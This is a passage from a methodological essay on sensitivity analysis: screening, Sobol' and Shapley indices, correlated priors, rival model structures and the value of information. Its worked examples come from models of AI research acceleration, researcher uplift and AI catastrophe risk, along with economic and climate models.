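Running a model 35,000 times is impractical if each run takes an hour. In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a screening method that finds the unimportant parameters first. The analyst runs the model at a random point in the parameter space, changes one parameter by a fixed step, and runs the model again. That parameter keeps its new value while the analyst changes the next one. After k + 1 runs, all k parameters have changed once. The analyst follows perhaps 20 such paths, each from a different starting point.

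Every move gives an elementary effect, the change in output divided by the size of the step. With each range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the effect of e_S in the example model is −0.555 on every path. The effect of e_T varies from 0.081 to 0.405, depending on e_C, and the effect of e_C varies from 0 to 0.324, depending on e_T. The average sizes, 0.555, 0.243 and 0.162, match the swings in the tornado chart. The variation between paths, which the tornado chart could not provide, shows that e_T and e_C either interact with something or have curved effects, but Morris's method does not show which.

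For 33 parameters, 20 paths take 680 runs. Averaging the absolute values of the effects is safer, because a parameter that raises the output on some paths and lowers it on others can otherwise appear to have little effect. The analyst can then fix the parameters with consistently small effects and use the remaining runs for a variance decomposition of the rest.

Another option is to calculate the indices from a fast approximation of the model, called a metamodel. Harenberg and colleagues fit a polynomial to 150 runs of their model and calculate the indices directly from its coefficients. The first-order indices settled after about 120 runs, and the indices for pairs after about 220. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) treats metamodels as a separate family of global methods, alongside screening and variance-based analysis.

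Rank correlations take even less computation. The analyst replaces each parameter value and each output with its position in the sorted list of draws, then correlates the two sets of positions. This works well when the output steadily rises or falls with the parameter, even if the relationship is curved, but it can miss an effect that changes direction. Gan's funding threshold is higher at a development time of 18 months than at either 9 or 36, so a rank correlation across that range could be close to zero.

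Rank correlations also miss effects that exist only through interactions. Suppose extra development time were as likely to reduce hazard as to increase it, so the prior for e_T ran from −0.5 to 0.5, and e_S had the narrower range of 0.15 to 0.25. A higher e_C would then amplify a benefit as often as a harm. Its rank correlation with L and its first-order index would both be exactly zero, but its total index would be 0.10. Anderson and colleagues found three earlier studies of climate models that ranked inputs by ordinary correlations or regression coefficients, which perform poorly when a model has curved effects or interactions.

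### Can AI progress accelerate itself?

Tadepalli's model shows how much the indices depend on the output. He tests for self-sustaining acceleration, which he calls a software intelligence explosion. It requires progress in both efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the research output that AI systems produce per unit of compute on tasks they can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks they can do at all.

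If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold back research, however cheap the rest becomes. If only capability improves, the lab spreads the same compute over more tasks and gains no additional AI labour. Both have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which gives two conditions:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R > 1

capability returns = k·s·g_h / ((1 − σ)·g_R) > 1

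The table lists the six inputs. The three growth rates are in log points a year, so a rate of 0.92 means that the quantity is multiplied by e^0.92, or about 2.5, every year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | log-normal |
| Growth of research labour, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | log-uniform |
| Growth of the AI time horizon, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | log-normal |
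| Share of horizon growth due to software, s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | uniform |
| Tail index of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | log-uniform |
| Substitution elasticity between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | uniform |

The efficiency condition compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of the research labour that produced it. At the baseline of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress from slowing.

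The capability condition is more complicated because nobody observes the automated share of research tasks. Tadepalli infers the growth of that share from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and that long tasks become rarer at a constant rate, which k measures. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work left to humans. He multiplies by s to remove the part of horizon growth that came from more training compute. He divides by 1 − σ to account for how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back research. When σ is low, automated work is a poor replacement for those tasks.

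Tadepalli's 200,000 draws treat the six inputs as independent. The efficiency condition holds in 56 percent of them and the capability condition in 85 percent, but both hold in only 49 percent. The capability condition alone holds in 37 percent, the efficiency condition alone in 7 percent, and neither in the other 7 percent. Sampling error in the 49 percent figure is only about 0.1 percentage points, so almost all of the doubt about it comes from the priors and the equations.

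The first column of the next table shows the first-order indices for whether both conditions hold, which he estimates using pick-freeze. The other columns divide up the variance in the logarithm of each ratio. He can calculate these shares from the priors alone, because taking logarithms turns each ratio into a sum of independent terms.

| Input | Whether both conditions hold | Log of efficiency returns | Log of capability returns |
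|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Growth of research labour | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Tail index | 0.02 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Substitution elasticity | 0.02 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Software share | 0.01 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Time-horizon growth | 0.00 | 0 | 0.02 |

The six indices in the first column sum to only 0.61, and interactions account for the other 0.39 of the variance. Tadepalli's group index for the five inputs other than efficiency growth is 0.24. Those inputs individually account for 0.16, so interactions among them contribute about 0.08. The remaining 0.31 comes from interactions between efficiency growth and at least one other input. The total index of efficiency growth is therefore 1 − 0.24, or 0.76.

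Most of these interactions come from turning the ratios into a yes-or-no answer. If efficiency grows at 1.0, the efficiency condition holds when research labour grows at 0.8 and fails when it grows at 1.1, so neither growth rate alone determines whether the condition holds. The logarithm of efficiency returns has no interactions.

### The low index of the substitution elasticity

The substitution elasticity has an index of only 0.02 for the yes-or-no answer, but it contributes about half of the variance in the log of capability returns, more than any other input. Capability returns usually exceed one by a wide margin, so even large changes in them often don't change the answer. In about half of the cases where they fall below one, efficiency has already failed.

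A small bundle shows what the low index can hide. Starting from the published baseline, where capability returns are 3.45, setting σ to its worst value of 0 lowers them to about 1.35. Setting the tail index to its worst value of 0.52 lowers them to about 1.38. The condition still holds in both cases, so an analyst who changed one input at a time would conclude that neither could reverse it. Setting both to their worst values gives

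0.52 × 0.46 × 1.93 / 0.86 ≈ 0.54,

and the condition fails clearly. This is not a remote corner of the priors. With the other inputs at baseline, about 15 percent of draws of σ and k give capability returns below one.

The low tail index of 0.52 doesn't require unusual data either. Tadepalli's baseline of 1.31 comes from METR's timed tasks, only 15 of which take more than four hours. Fitting the same formula to the 27 tasks longer than one hour gives 0.52.

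If σ were fixed at 0 and the other five inputs kept their priors, both conditions would hold in about 34 percent of draws. If σ were 0.83, they would hold in about 56 percent. Learning σ can therefore move the share by at most 22 points, which limits its first-order index to about 0.05 under any prior between these two values. Values above 0.83 would change the share little, because the capability condition already holds in almost every draw there. The low index therefore doesn't result only from the range Tadepalli chose for σ. That range is uncertain, since nobody has estimated this elasticity directly and he took the upper limit from GATE.

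σ's index of 0.02 depends on the priors for the other inputs. If the tail index were known to be 0.52, moving σ from 0 to 0.83 would raise the share of draws that meet both conditions from about 2 to 56 percent. An analyst who fixed σ because its index was low would miss this effect.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the shortage of compute for experiments, so the low index for σ also isn't evidence that compute bottlenecks are unimportant. σ describes only how well the work of AI researchers substitutes for human work, and no value of it would represent that shortage.

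The high index of efficiency growth is also worth checking because it depends partly on the width of the prior. Tadepalli pools four estimates, giving half the weight to one of 1.17, based on the falling price of running open AI models. The other half is split equally among 0.99 from language-model training, 0.92 from image recognition, and 0.09 from algorithmic improvements whose benefits don't depend on scale. He sets the spread of the prior by averaging the four sources' margins of error, which ignores how much the sources disagree. The resulting range of 0.42 to 2.02 excludes his lowest estimate, 0.09.

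Suppose each draw instead picked one of the four sources, with the same weights, and then a value from that source's own range. The efficiency condition would hold in about 57 percent of draws, almost the same as before, because the higher estimate from prices offsets the estimate of 0.09. But more draws would fall far from the threshold, so the index of efficiency growth would probably be even higher, and its first place seems secure within this model. In the actual draws, both conditions hold in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

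### Two rankings compared with one-at-a-time results

Harenberg and colleagues tested both kinds of analysis on a standard business-cycle model, in which random changes in productivity cause booms and recessions. One output was the variance of production in the model relative to its variance in actual data. They first moved each of the eight parameters from its lower bound to its baseline, with the others at their lower bounds. They then moved each from its baseline to its upper bound, with the others at baseline. The two most important parameters switched order between the first set of changes and the second.

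Those parameters are the size of productivity shocks and their persistence, the fraction of a shock that carries over into the next quarter. The variance of productivity equals the squared shock size divided by one minus the squared persistence. Putting the published ranges into that formula shows why the order can change.

| Starting point | Effect of raising persistence | Effect of raising shock size |
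|---|---|---|
| Lower bounds (0.92 and 0.005) | +58% | +96% |
| Baseline (0.95 and 0.007) | +146% | +65% |

Persistence matters far more as it approaches 1, because each shock then takes much longer to fade. With uniform priors over the full ranges, the formula gives first-order indices of 0.575 for persistence and 0.365 for shock size, with 0.060 for their interaction. Harenberg and colleagues also found that persistence ranked first in the full model. Only one other parameter, capital's share of income, noticeably affected this output, so the assumptions about people's preferences had no noticeable effect.

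Anderson and colleagues made a similar comparison with DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy. Nordhaus had chosen eight uncertain inputs and moved each one to six standard deviations from its mean. Climate sensitivity and productivity growth had the second and third largest effects on the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more ton, but their order depended on how far they were moved. At one standard deviation, climate sensitivity raised the cost from $28 to $38 and productivity growth raised it to $36. At two, productivity growth had the larger effect, raising the cost to $48, compared with $46 for climate sensitivity. At three, climate sensitivity again had the larger effect.

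For their own ranking, Anderson and colleagues sampled from Nordhaus's priors and measured how much the whole distribution of the output changes when one input becomes known. They preferred this to a share of variance because variance can be a poor measure of uncertainty when the output is skewed. The method produces a single ranking, and nobody has to choose how far to move each input. The three leading inputs for the social cost of carbon were still the damage coefficient, climate sensitivity and productivity growth. For emissions in 2105, productivity growth still ranked first, but several inputs that had looked negligible when varied one at a time mattered.

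They used variance-based indices and found that interactions between pairs of inputs accounted for 42 percent of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61 percent for emissions. The largest interaction for the social cost of carbon was between productivity growth and the price of a backstop technology, one that could replace all fossil fuels. When Nordhaus varied inputs one at a time, changing that price by as much as six standard deviations left the social cost of carbon at about $28, so the price's bar in a tornado chart would have had almost no length.

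The ranking changed much more when Anderson and colleagues varied all 51 inputs of DICE. None of Nordhaus's eight inputs ranked first for any of the five outputs they examined. For the social cost of carbon, the elasticity of output with respect to capital ranked first, the exponent in the damage function second, and climate sensitivity third. Productivity growth fell to eleventh.

Part of that change comes from the ranges. Anderson and colleagues lacked separate evidence for each of the 51 inputs, so they varied all of them by 10 percent either way. Their results were consistent at 5 and 20 percent, but using the same percentage for every input doesn't reflect how well economists know each one. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) started from Nordhaus's priors and tried 19 sets of distributions, and climate sensitivity ranked first throughout.

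The result for all 51 inputs is stronger evidence against choosing a short list in advance. An input that stays fixed has an index of zero, however important it is. *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models*, which applies Sobol' indices to DICE, also warns against using expert judgment to narrow the list before the analysis. It finds that the ranking of inputs changes with the measure of cost, the date and the emissions policy, so a list chosen for one output may leave out the main driver of another.

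## When the priors are not independent or the equations are in doubt

The variance calculations so far assume that the priors are independent and that the equations are right. If either assumption is wrong, the ranking of the elasticities can change, and drawing more samples won't reveal the error.

### Three sources of dependence

Two parameters may share a cause. If the need for experiments on large models limits both capability and safety research, both will respond strongly to compute, so e_C and e_S will both be high. But a high e_C could instead go with a low e_S if extra compute produces unfamiliar systems so quickly that existing safety methods stop working.

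Two estimates that rely on the same data can have linked errors even when the quantities are unrelated. In Tadepalli's model, the estimates of time-horizon growth and the tail index of task lengths both rely on METR's timings of skilled people. Suppose those timings exaggerate the differences between short and long tasks, so that the measured time is the true time raised to the power 1.2. Measured horizon growth is then 1.2 times the true rate, and the measured tail index is the true value divided by 1.2. Capability returns depend on the product of the two, so the error cancels. Drawing the two values independently loses this cancellation and overstates the uncertainty caused by the timing error.

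Parameters also become dependent when they must jointly reproduce an observed total, as e_C and e_T would if data fixed only their product.

### What a link does to the example model

The table shows how perfect links between two elasticities change the results. Each elasticity keeps its original prior, so a list of the priors would look the same in all four cases.

| Link | Variance of L | Draws in which hazard rises |
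|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0335 | 22% |
| e_C and e_S high together | 0.0185 | 13% |
| e_C high when e_S is low | 0.0485 | 27% |
| e_C and e_T high together | 0.0399 | 27% |

When e_C and e_S are high together, their effects offset each other, because slower research adds a lot of time in the same draws where safety compute protects well. Reversing the correlation puts the two harmful values in the same draws.

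Neither of these links changes the mean of L from −0.156, but linking e_C and e_T raises it to −0.129, because the model multiplies the two and linking them raises the average of their product. An analyst who expects this link, for instance because AI agents will do most of the research, should therefore expect a smaller benefit as well as a wider spread.

Perfect links between e_C and e_S are extreme cases. If the two are perfectly linked in the same direction in half of the draws and independent in the other half, the correlation is 0.5, the variance is 0.0260 and hazard rises in 17 percent of draws. An analyst with no estimate of the correlation can at least run the two extremes and see whether the conclusion changes.

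### Why the variance no longer divides into shares

With independent priors, the variance of L is a sum of separate terms. A correlation between e_C and e_S adds a term that belongs to both. When they are high together, e_S contributes 0.0256, e_C contributes 0.0022, and their covariance contributes −0.0150. The e_S term alone exceeds the total variance of 0.0185, so it can't be a share of that total. Nothing in the equations determines how to divide the negative term between e_C and e_S. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that the decomposition is no longer unique when inputs are dependent, so a Sobol' index is no longer a percentage of explained variance.

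The analyst can still calculate the first-order and total indices. The next table compares them with Shapley effects, which divide the whole variance among the parameters.

| Elasticity | First-order, independent | Total, independent | Shapley, independent | First-order, linked | Total, linked | Shapley, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_S | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.35 |
| e_T | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
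| e_C | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Sum | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1 | 1.65 | 0.31 | 1 |

In the linked case, the first-order index of e_C rises from 0.07 to 0.69 because anyone who learns e_C also learns e_S. Each index means the same as before, but the indices now sum to more than one because the same information is counted under both e_C and e_S.

Both have a total index of zero, because once the analyst knows one of the pair, the other adds no information. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, give a simpler case in which the output is the sum of two perfectly correlated inputs. Each input has a total index of zero, although together they determine the output completely. An analyst who followed the usual rule and fixed every parameter with a low total index would fix the pair in the example model and lose more than two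 thirds of the variance.

Dependence also breaks the pick-freeze method. Suppose e_C and e_S always move together, so that an e_C of 0.4 implies an e_S of 0.1. Replacing that e_S with 0.3 from another row creates a combination that the prior rules out. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) describes attempts to extend the variance decomposition to dependent inputs. Even ordinary correlated normal distributions fail to meet the requirements of these extensions, one of which is that every combination of individually possible values must be possible. The resulting measures of importance can also be negative, so a parameter with no effect may rank above one that matters.

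If only a few parameters are linked, the easiest solution is to treat them as a group. In the linked example, e_C and e_S together account for 69 percent of the variance, e_T for 27 percent, and the interaction between e_T and the pair for 4 percent. These shares are valid because e_T is independent of the pair. But they don't divide the 69 percent between e_C and e_S. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, consider this a serious drawback when an analyst needs a result for each input.

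### What Shapley effects offer

A parameter's Shapley effect is the extra variance it explains, averaged over every order in which the analyst might learn the parameters. The statistician Art Owen proposed this measure in 2014, and Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) studied it for dependent inputs in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*.

In the linked example, e_T explains 27 percent of the variance if the analyst learns it first. If the analyst already knows e_C, e_S or both, e_T explains the remaining 31 percent. It comes first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley effect is 0.29. The other two elasticities share the rest equally.

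Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to one, even when the inputs are dependent. They also give equal shares to two inputs that determine each other exactly, whatever their coefficients. Owen and Prieur defend this with an extreme example, the function 1,000,000·x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always a million times x₂. Knowing either input is enough to know the output, even though the first seems far more important.

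That argument makes sense if importance means information about the output, but less sense if the analyst wants to know which causal link matters. In the linked example, e_C and e_S have the same Shapley effect, although the equation responds much more strongly to e_S. If a policy could change e_S without changing e_C, the equal shares would be a poor guide to the policy's effect.

An input can even receive credit when it doesn't appear in the equations. Suppose the output is x₁, and x₂ is a second standard normal variable whose correlation with x₁ is ρ. Iooss and Prieur show that x₂ has a Shapley effect of ρ²/2. In the example model with otherwise independent priors, a survey score that tracked e_S perfectly but wasn't in the equations would receive half of e_S's 0.77. Statisticians call this "Shapley's joke", according to *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity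 analysis* (2023).

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) proposes a different way to divide the variance, which assigns zero to inputs the model doesn't use, even if they are correlated with inputs it does use. Cho and Joseph compare this method with Shapley effects on the function x₁ + x₂ + 0.001·x₃, where x₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The Shapley effect of x₃ is 0.20, but its proportional marginal effect is about 0.0000005. If the two methods give very different values for a parameter, much of its apparent importance probably comes from its correlation with another parameter.

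Shapley effects also combine the contributions of interaction and dependence, as Hirono and Goda (2026) point out in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*. A parameter may have a high Shapley effect because it multiplies another parameter or because it is correlated with one. Iooss and Prieur conclude that a Shapley effect near zero is good grounds for fixing a parameter, but a high one doesn't show precisely which parameter to investigate first. In the linked example, learning e_S would remove 69 percent of the variance, about twice its Shapley effect.

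### What they cost

A full calculation needs the variance explained by every possible subset of parameters, and the number of subsets roughly doubles with each added parameter. In *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo (2020) show how to calculate this variance once for each subset instead of repeating the calculation for every ordering of the parameters. For eight parameters, this reduces the work from about 320,000 blocks of model runs to 256. They consider about 20 parameters feasible if the model runs almost instantly. For larger models, the analyst can average over a random selection of orderings, as Song and colleagues do.

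Sampling can be a bigger obstacle than the number of subsets. To find the variance explained by a subset, the analyst has to hold some parameters fixed and redraw the others from their distribution given the fixed values. Suppose the analyst first draws the future capability of AI agents, then draws e_C and e_T from distributions that depend on it. Drawing all three in that order is easy, but redrawing capability with e_C fixed requires the distribution of capability given e_C, which may have no simple formula. Hirono and Goda developed their method for models of this kind.

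When each run is slow, a metamodel can help, but its accuracy matters. Iooss and Prieur fitted one to a standard test function with two correlated inputs. With 200 runs, it predicted the function well and gave satisfactory estimates of the Shapley effects. The estimates got worse quickly as the number of runs fell to 100 and then 50.

When the inputs are independent and interact little, the first-order and total indices already agree closely, so none of this is necessary. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) applies the same division to the yes-or-no question of whether the output crosses a threshold.

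### When an observed total removes the main driver

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note published by METR, Kwa (2026) asks how many times as much research each person produced as a result, and calls this multiple the researcher uplift, U.

The answer seems to depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. If the two are complements, cheap code soon runs into a shortage of ideas and experiments. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI (β = 0.5), that AI speeds up only coding, and that researchers divide their time in the most productive way. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, uplift is

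U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

Nobody observes g directly. The report from Anthropic gives M, the ratio of new to old code output, which also depends on how researchers reallocate their time:

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

When σ is 1, the first formula becomes U = g^β and M equals g, so uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. The table shows the results for other values of σ. The last column comes from fixing g at 8 in the first formula, as an analyst might do after mistaking code output for coding speed.

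| σ | Coding speed-up needed for M = 8 | Time spent coding | Uplift with M = 8 | Uplift with g = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 5.70 |

If coding and other work are complements, researchers move time away from coding, so total code output can rise eightfold only if coding has become far more than eight times as fast. The higher speed raises uplift, but the lower value of each extra line of code reduces it. If the two are substitutes, both effects reverse. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, an interactive version of the calculation, gives an uplift within 3 percent of 2.83 for any σ from 0.5 to 2.

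The cancellation is so close partly by luck. For σ near 1, the change in uplift is approximately

Δ ln U ≈ β(1 − β)·[−ln M + (ln M)²/2]·(σ − 1).

The bracket is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and only 0.08 when M is 8. If code output had risen 50-fold, the bracket would be 3.7, and raising σ by 0.1 would increase uplift by almost 10 percent.

Independent priors would have made the substitution elasticity, σ, look like a major source of uncertainty. Suppose an analyst drew σ from 0.5 to 2 and g from 4.8 to 23.3, the ranges in the first three rows of the table. Uplift would be 1.9 at the lowest values of both and about 12 at the highest. But both cases contradict the observation, because the low one implies that code output only tripled and the high one implies that it rose about 45-fold.

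The observation also narrows the prior for σ. If coding and other work were perfect complements, code output could at most double. At a σ of 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast, and researchers would spend only 3.5 percent of their time on it. Kwa considers such values implausible and puts σ at 0.5 or more.

σ barely affects the result, which depends mainly on β and M. When σ is 1, raising β from 0.4 to 0.6 raises uplift from 2.3 to 3.5. Kwa fixes β for simplicity and writes that a more thorough analysis should vary it. M may overstate useful output because AI systems can write longer code for the same purpose and researchers now produce code they would not have bothered to write by hand. Others at METR disagree with his conclusions. One colleague guesses that the real increase in code may be closer to 2.5-fold, which would give an uplift of about 1.6 in the simplest version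 of the model.

Kwa also tries different equations, in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code. Uplift then falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. This change moves the result further than varying σ from 0.5 to 2 does, and an analyst could not have found it by changing the prior on σ.

### Structure as a switch

When the equations are in doubt, the analyst can write rival versions of the model and treat the choice between them as a switch. Each version gets its own baseline result, share of draws and ranking. The versions should differ for a stated reason, as the members of a bundle should.

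In the example model, safety compute reduces all of the hazard. A rival version could assume that it reduces only the danger from new capabilities, for instance because laboratories use it to test systems before release. It would then do nothing about dangers that build up while systems are in use, such as theft of the software. If e_T is the share of the hazard that grows with the length of development, cumulative hazard changes by the factor

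(1 − e_T)·4^(−e_S) + e_T·(3/2)^e_C.

At the baseline this is 0.5 × 0.758 + 0.5 × 1.275, or 1.017.

| Result | Original equations | Rival equations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hazard at baseline | −14% | +2% |
| Draws in which hazard rises | 22% | 56% |
| Swing in log hazard from e_S | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Swing in log hazard from e_T | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Swing in log hazard from e_C | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The two columns use the same priors, but the sign of the baseline result and the main driver both change. They change because e_T now has two effects. A higher value makes delay more dangerous and shrinks the part of the hazard that safety compute can reduce. If the rival model is closer to the truth, someone who spent months narrowing the range of e_S in the original model would have worked on the wrong parameter.

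### Adding dates to a model of AI risk

Structural assumptions are easy to miss when a model has no parameter for what it omits. One common way to estimate the risk from AI, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used in 2021, is to list several events that must all happen before a catastrophe and multiply their probabilities. Such a model has no dates, so it can't represent the possibility that researchers learn to make AI safe after dangerous systems exist but before a catastrophe occurs.

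An entrant in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy added dates, taken from a survey of people interested in AI risk, to a model of this kind. In the new version, the outcome depends on whether an out-of-control AI, a solution to the safety problem or an unrelated disaster comes first. The entrant kept the probabilities of the individual steps at their averages, so that any change in the result would come from the structure. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

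The reason is the spread of the survey answers. The median date for a catastrophe was in the mid-2050s and the median date for a solution was 2060, so if we compare only the medians, the solution arrives too late. But about a fifth of the answers placed the solution first, and simulating the whole spread takes those answers into account.

The 6.7 percent is not necessarily a better estimate. Some of the reduction comes from cases where another disaster, such as a nuclear war, happens before the AI catastrophe can, and that is not a gain in safety. The model also assumes that one discovery eliminates the risk, and some of the survey questions were ambiguous. The comparison is still good evidence that a choice nobody had listed as a parameter can change the result by about a third.

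### When the sign depends on the form of competition

The sign of an effect can also depend on the model's structure. Modeling Cooperation describes an interactive version of a model from a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager and colleagues. In the model, companies compete to build AI, and each can gain performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes any level of performance safer, but it also lets companies push for more performance to beat their rivals. This response, called risk compensation, can cancel the whole safety benefit.

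How much companies respond to a safety breakthrough depends on where they start. Companies already at the highest performance they can practically reach can't trade the new safety for more performance, so the breakthrough reduces risk. It therefore helps most reliably when companies had been taking little care. This conclusion also depends on the model's assumption that safety research doesn't itself raise the limit on performance.

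In the model, a safety improvement can increase total risk only if it applies at every level of performance and a particular equation determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers both conditions restrictive and the outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice". These conditions are the most important part of the finding, so it is more useful to switch each one on and off and report where the effect on total risk changes sign than to report only that safety research can backfire.

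The example model has no competitors, so it assumes that this response is zero. Its prior for e_S starts at 0, which excludes any net harm from safety compute. An analyst who takes risk compensation seriously could extend the prior below zero, but that would represent only the size of the effect. A model with competing companies could also show when the effect is likely to occur.

### Averaging the structures or keeping them apart

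The case for averaging is that a lab has to choose a single safety share, whether the original equations or the rival ones are correct. If it wants the lowest expected hazard, it should weight each version's result by how plausible it finds that version. If it refuses to assign weights and uses only the original equations, it is in effect giving the rival a weight of zero.

Averaging also lets the analyst rank the switch alongside the elasticities. If the two versions of the example model get equal weight, hazard rises in 39 percent of all draws. Learning which version is right would remove about 12 percent of the variance in whether hazard rises.

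The weights given to different versions of the equations are usually even less well supported than the priors. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to test which version predicts better. Weighting the versions equally doesn't solve this, because an analyst who wrote four slight variations of the original equations and one different form would give the original form 80 percent of the average. All of the versions may also be far from the truth.

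Averaging can also produce a result that nobody believes. The 39 percent average doesn't show that the two versions have different baselines and differ in which elasticity matters most. Averaging Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity between compute and labour would likewise give 1.24, which neither regression supports.

It is better to report each structure separately first and average them only for a specific decision. Even then, the analyst may not need to choose the weights. Averaged over the priors, the lab's shift lowers cumulative hazard by 13 percent with the original equations and raises it by 2.4 percent with the rival equations. The shift therefore lowers expected cumulative hazard unless the rival equations have a weight above about 84 percent. Two people who give them weights of 30 and 70 percent can disagree about the structure and still agree on the decision. If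 their weights were 70 and 95 percent, they would have to settle the structural question first, and a better estimate of any one elasticity might not help.

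## Deciding which parameter is worth measuring

Learning a parameter helps the lab in the example model only if some of the parameter's possible values would change the lab's decision. If the lab can pay for one study before it decides, e_S seems the obvious subject because it contributes 77 percent of the variance in the log change in hazard, but that large share alone does not justify the study.

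The starting hazard, for example, strongly affects the final probability of catastrophe, but it doesn't change which policy is better in the example model, and it doesn't change Gan's funding threshold. If the lab also cared about lost services, the starting hazard would affect whether the reduction in risk was worth the services lost, and measuring it could be valuable.

### The value of learning a parameter

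The expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI, is the average improvement in a decision's payoff when the decision-maker learns a parameter exactly before choosing. If V_d is the payoff of option d and X is the parameter,

EVPPI(X) = E_X[ max_d E(V_d | X) ] − max_d E(V_d).

The subtracted term is the expected payoff of the option that looks best today. In the other term, the decision-maker learns X, averages each option's payoff over everything still unknown and picks the option with the highest average. The outer expectation averages the result over the possible values of X. EVPPI is never negative, because the decision-maker can always stick with the original choice.

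In the example model, let the payoff be the fall in log hazard, which is −L if the lab shifts compute and zero if it doesn't. The lab currently expects a payoff of 0.156 from shifting, so it shifts. Once it knows e_S, it expects 1.386·e_S − 0.122, which is negative if e_S is below the switching value of 0.088. About 22 percent of the prior is below that value, and in those cases the lab avoids an average rise of 0.061 in log hazard by not shifting. Learning e_S is therefore worth 0.22 × 0.061, or about 0.013, which is roughly a 1.3 percent reduction in hazard.

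Learning e_T alone is worth nothing, because the lab shifts compute whatever value it finds. The expected payoff from shifting is then 0.277 − 0.243·e_T, which is still 0.034 when e_T is 1. Learning e_C alone is also worth nothing, since the lowest expected payoff is 0.075. Learning both can change the decision, because the expected payoff is then 0.277 − 0.405·e_C·e_T, which is negative in about 7 percent of draws.

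| What the lab learns | Chance that the decision changes | Average gain when it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| e_T or e_C alone | 0 | none | 0 |
| e_C and e_T | 7% | 0.041 | 0.003 |
| e_S | 22% | 0.061 | 0.013 |
| e_S and e_C | 22% | 0.070 | 0.015 |
| e_S and e_T | 22% | 0.081 | 0.018 |
| All three | 22% | 0.093 | 0.020 |

Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) note in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* that the value of measuring a group of parameters can be larger or smaller than the sum of the values of measuring each one alone. A group can therefore be worth measuring even when no single parameter in it is.

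Each value in the table is the chance that the decision changes multiplied by the average gain when it does. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, recommend EVPPI because it combines the two. The chance alone can mislead because it is 22 percent in every row that includes e_S, even though the value in those rows rises from 0.013 to 0.020.

Felli and Hazen tested the measure on a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best option, surgery followed by radiation, had an expected value of 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had varied parameters one or two at a time and judged five of them important. Felli and Hazen assigned priors based on the published ranges and found that learning the exact value of any one of the five was worth less than 1.2 percent of the 108 weeks. The most valuable parameter to learn was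 the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the original analysts had not judged important.

### Estimating the value from model runs

Most models need simulation. The direct method uses two nested loops. The outer loop draws a value of X. The inner loop holds X fixed, draws the other parameters many times, and averages each option's payoff. The analyst records the best average for each value of X, takes the mean of these best averages, and subtracts the expected payoff of today's best option.

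This method overestimates the value of learning a parameter when the inner loop has few draws, because the option with the highest noisy average tends to be one whose average is high by chance. The true value of learning e_T is zero. With ten inner draws for each e_T, the estimate would be about 0.001. With one inner draw, it would be about 0.020, the value of learning all three elasticities, because the analyst would in effect be choosing with full knowledge of each draw.

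The nested method can also be very slow. A thousand outer draws with a thousand inner draws each require a million model runs, and one run of a medical model may simulate thousands of patients. Dependent priors make the inner draws difficult for the same reason they make Shapley effects difficult to calculate.

Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2013), in *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, use regression to avoid the inner loop. The analyst starts with an ordinary Monte Carlo sample that records every option's payoff in each draw. Regressing each option's payoff on X gives a curve that estimates its expected payoff at each value of X. The analyst finds the highest curve value at each draw's X and averages these maxima across draws, then subtracts the highest average of any single curve. Only differences between options matter, so a choice between two options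 needs one regression.

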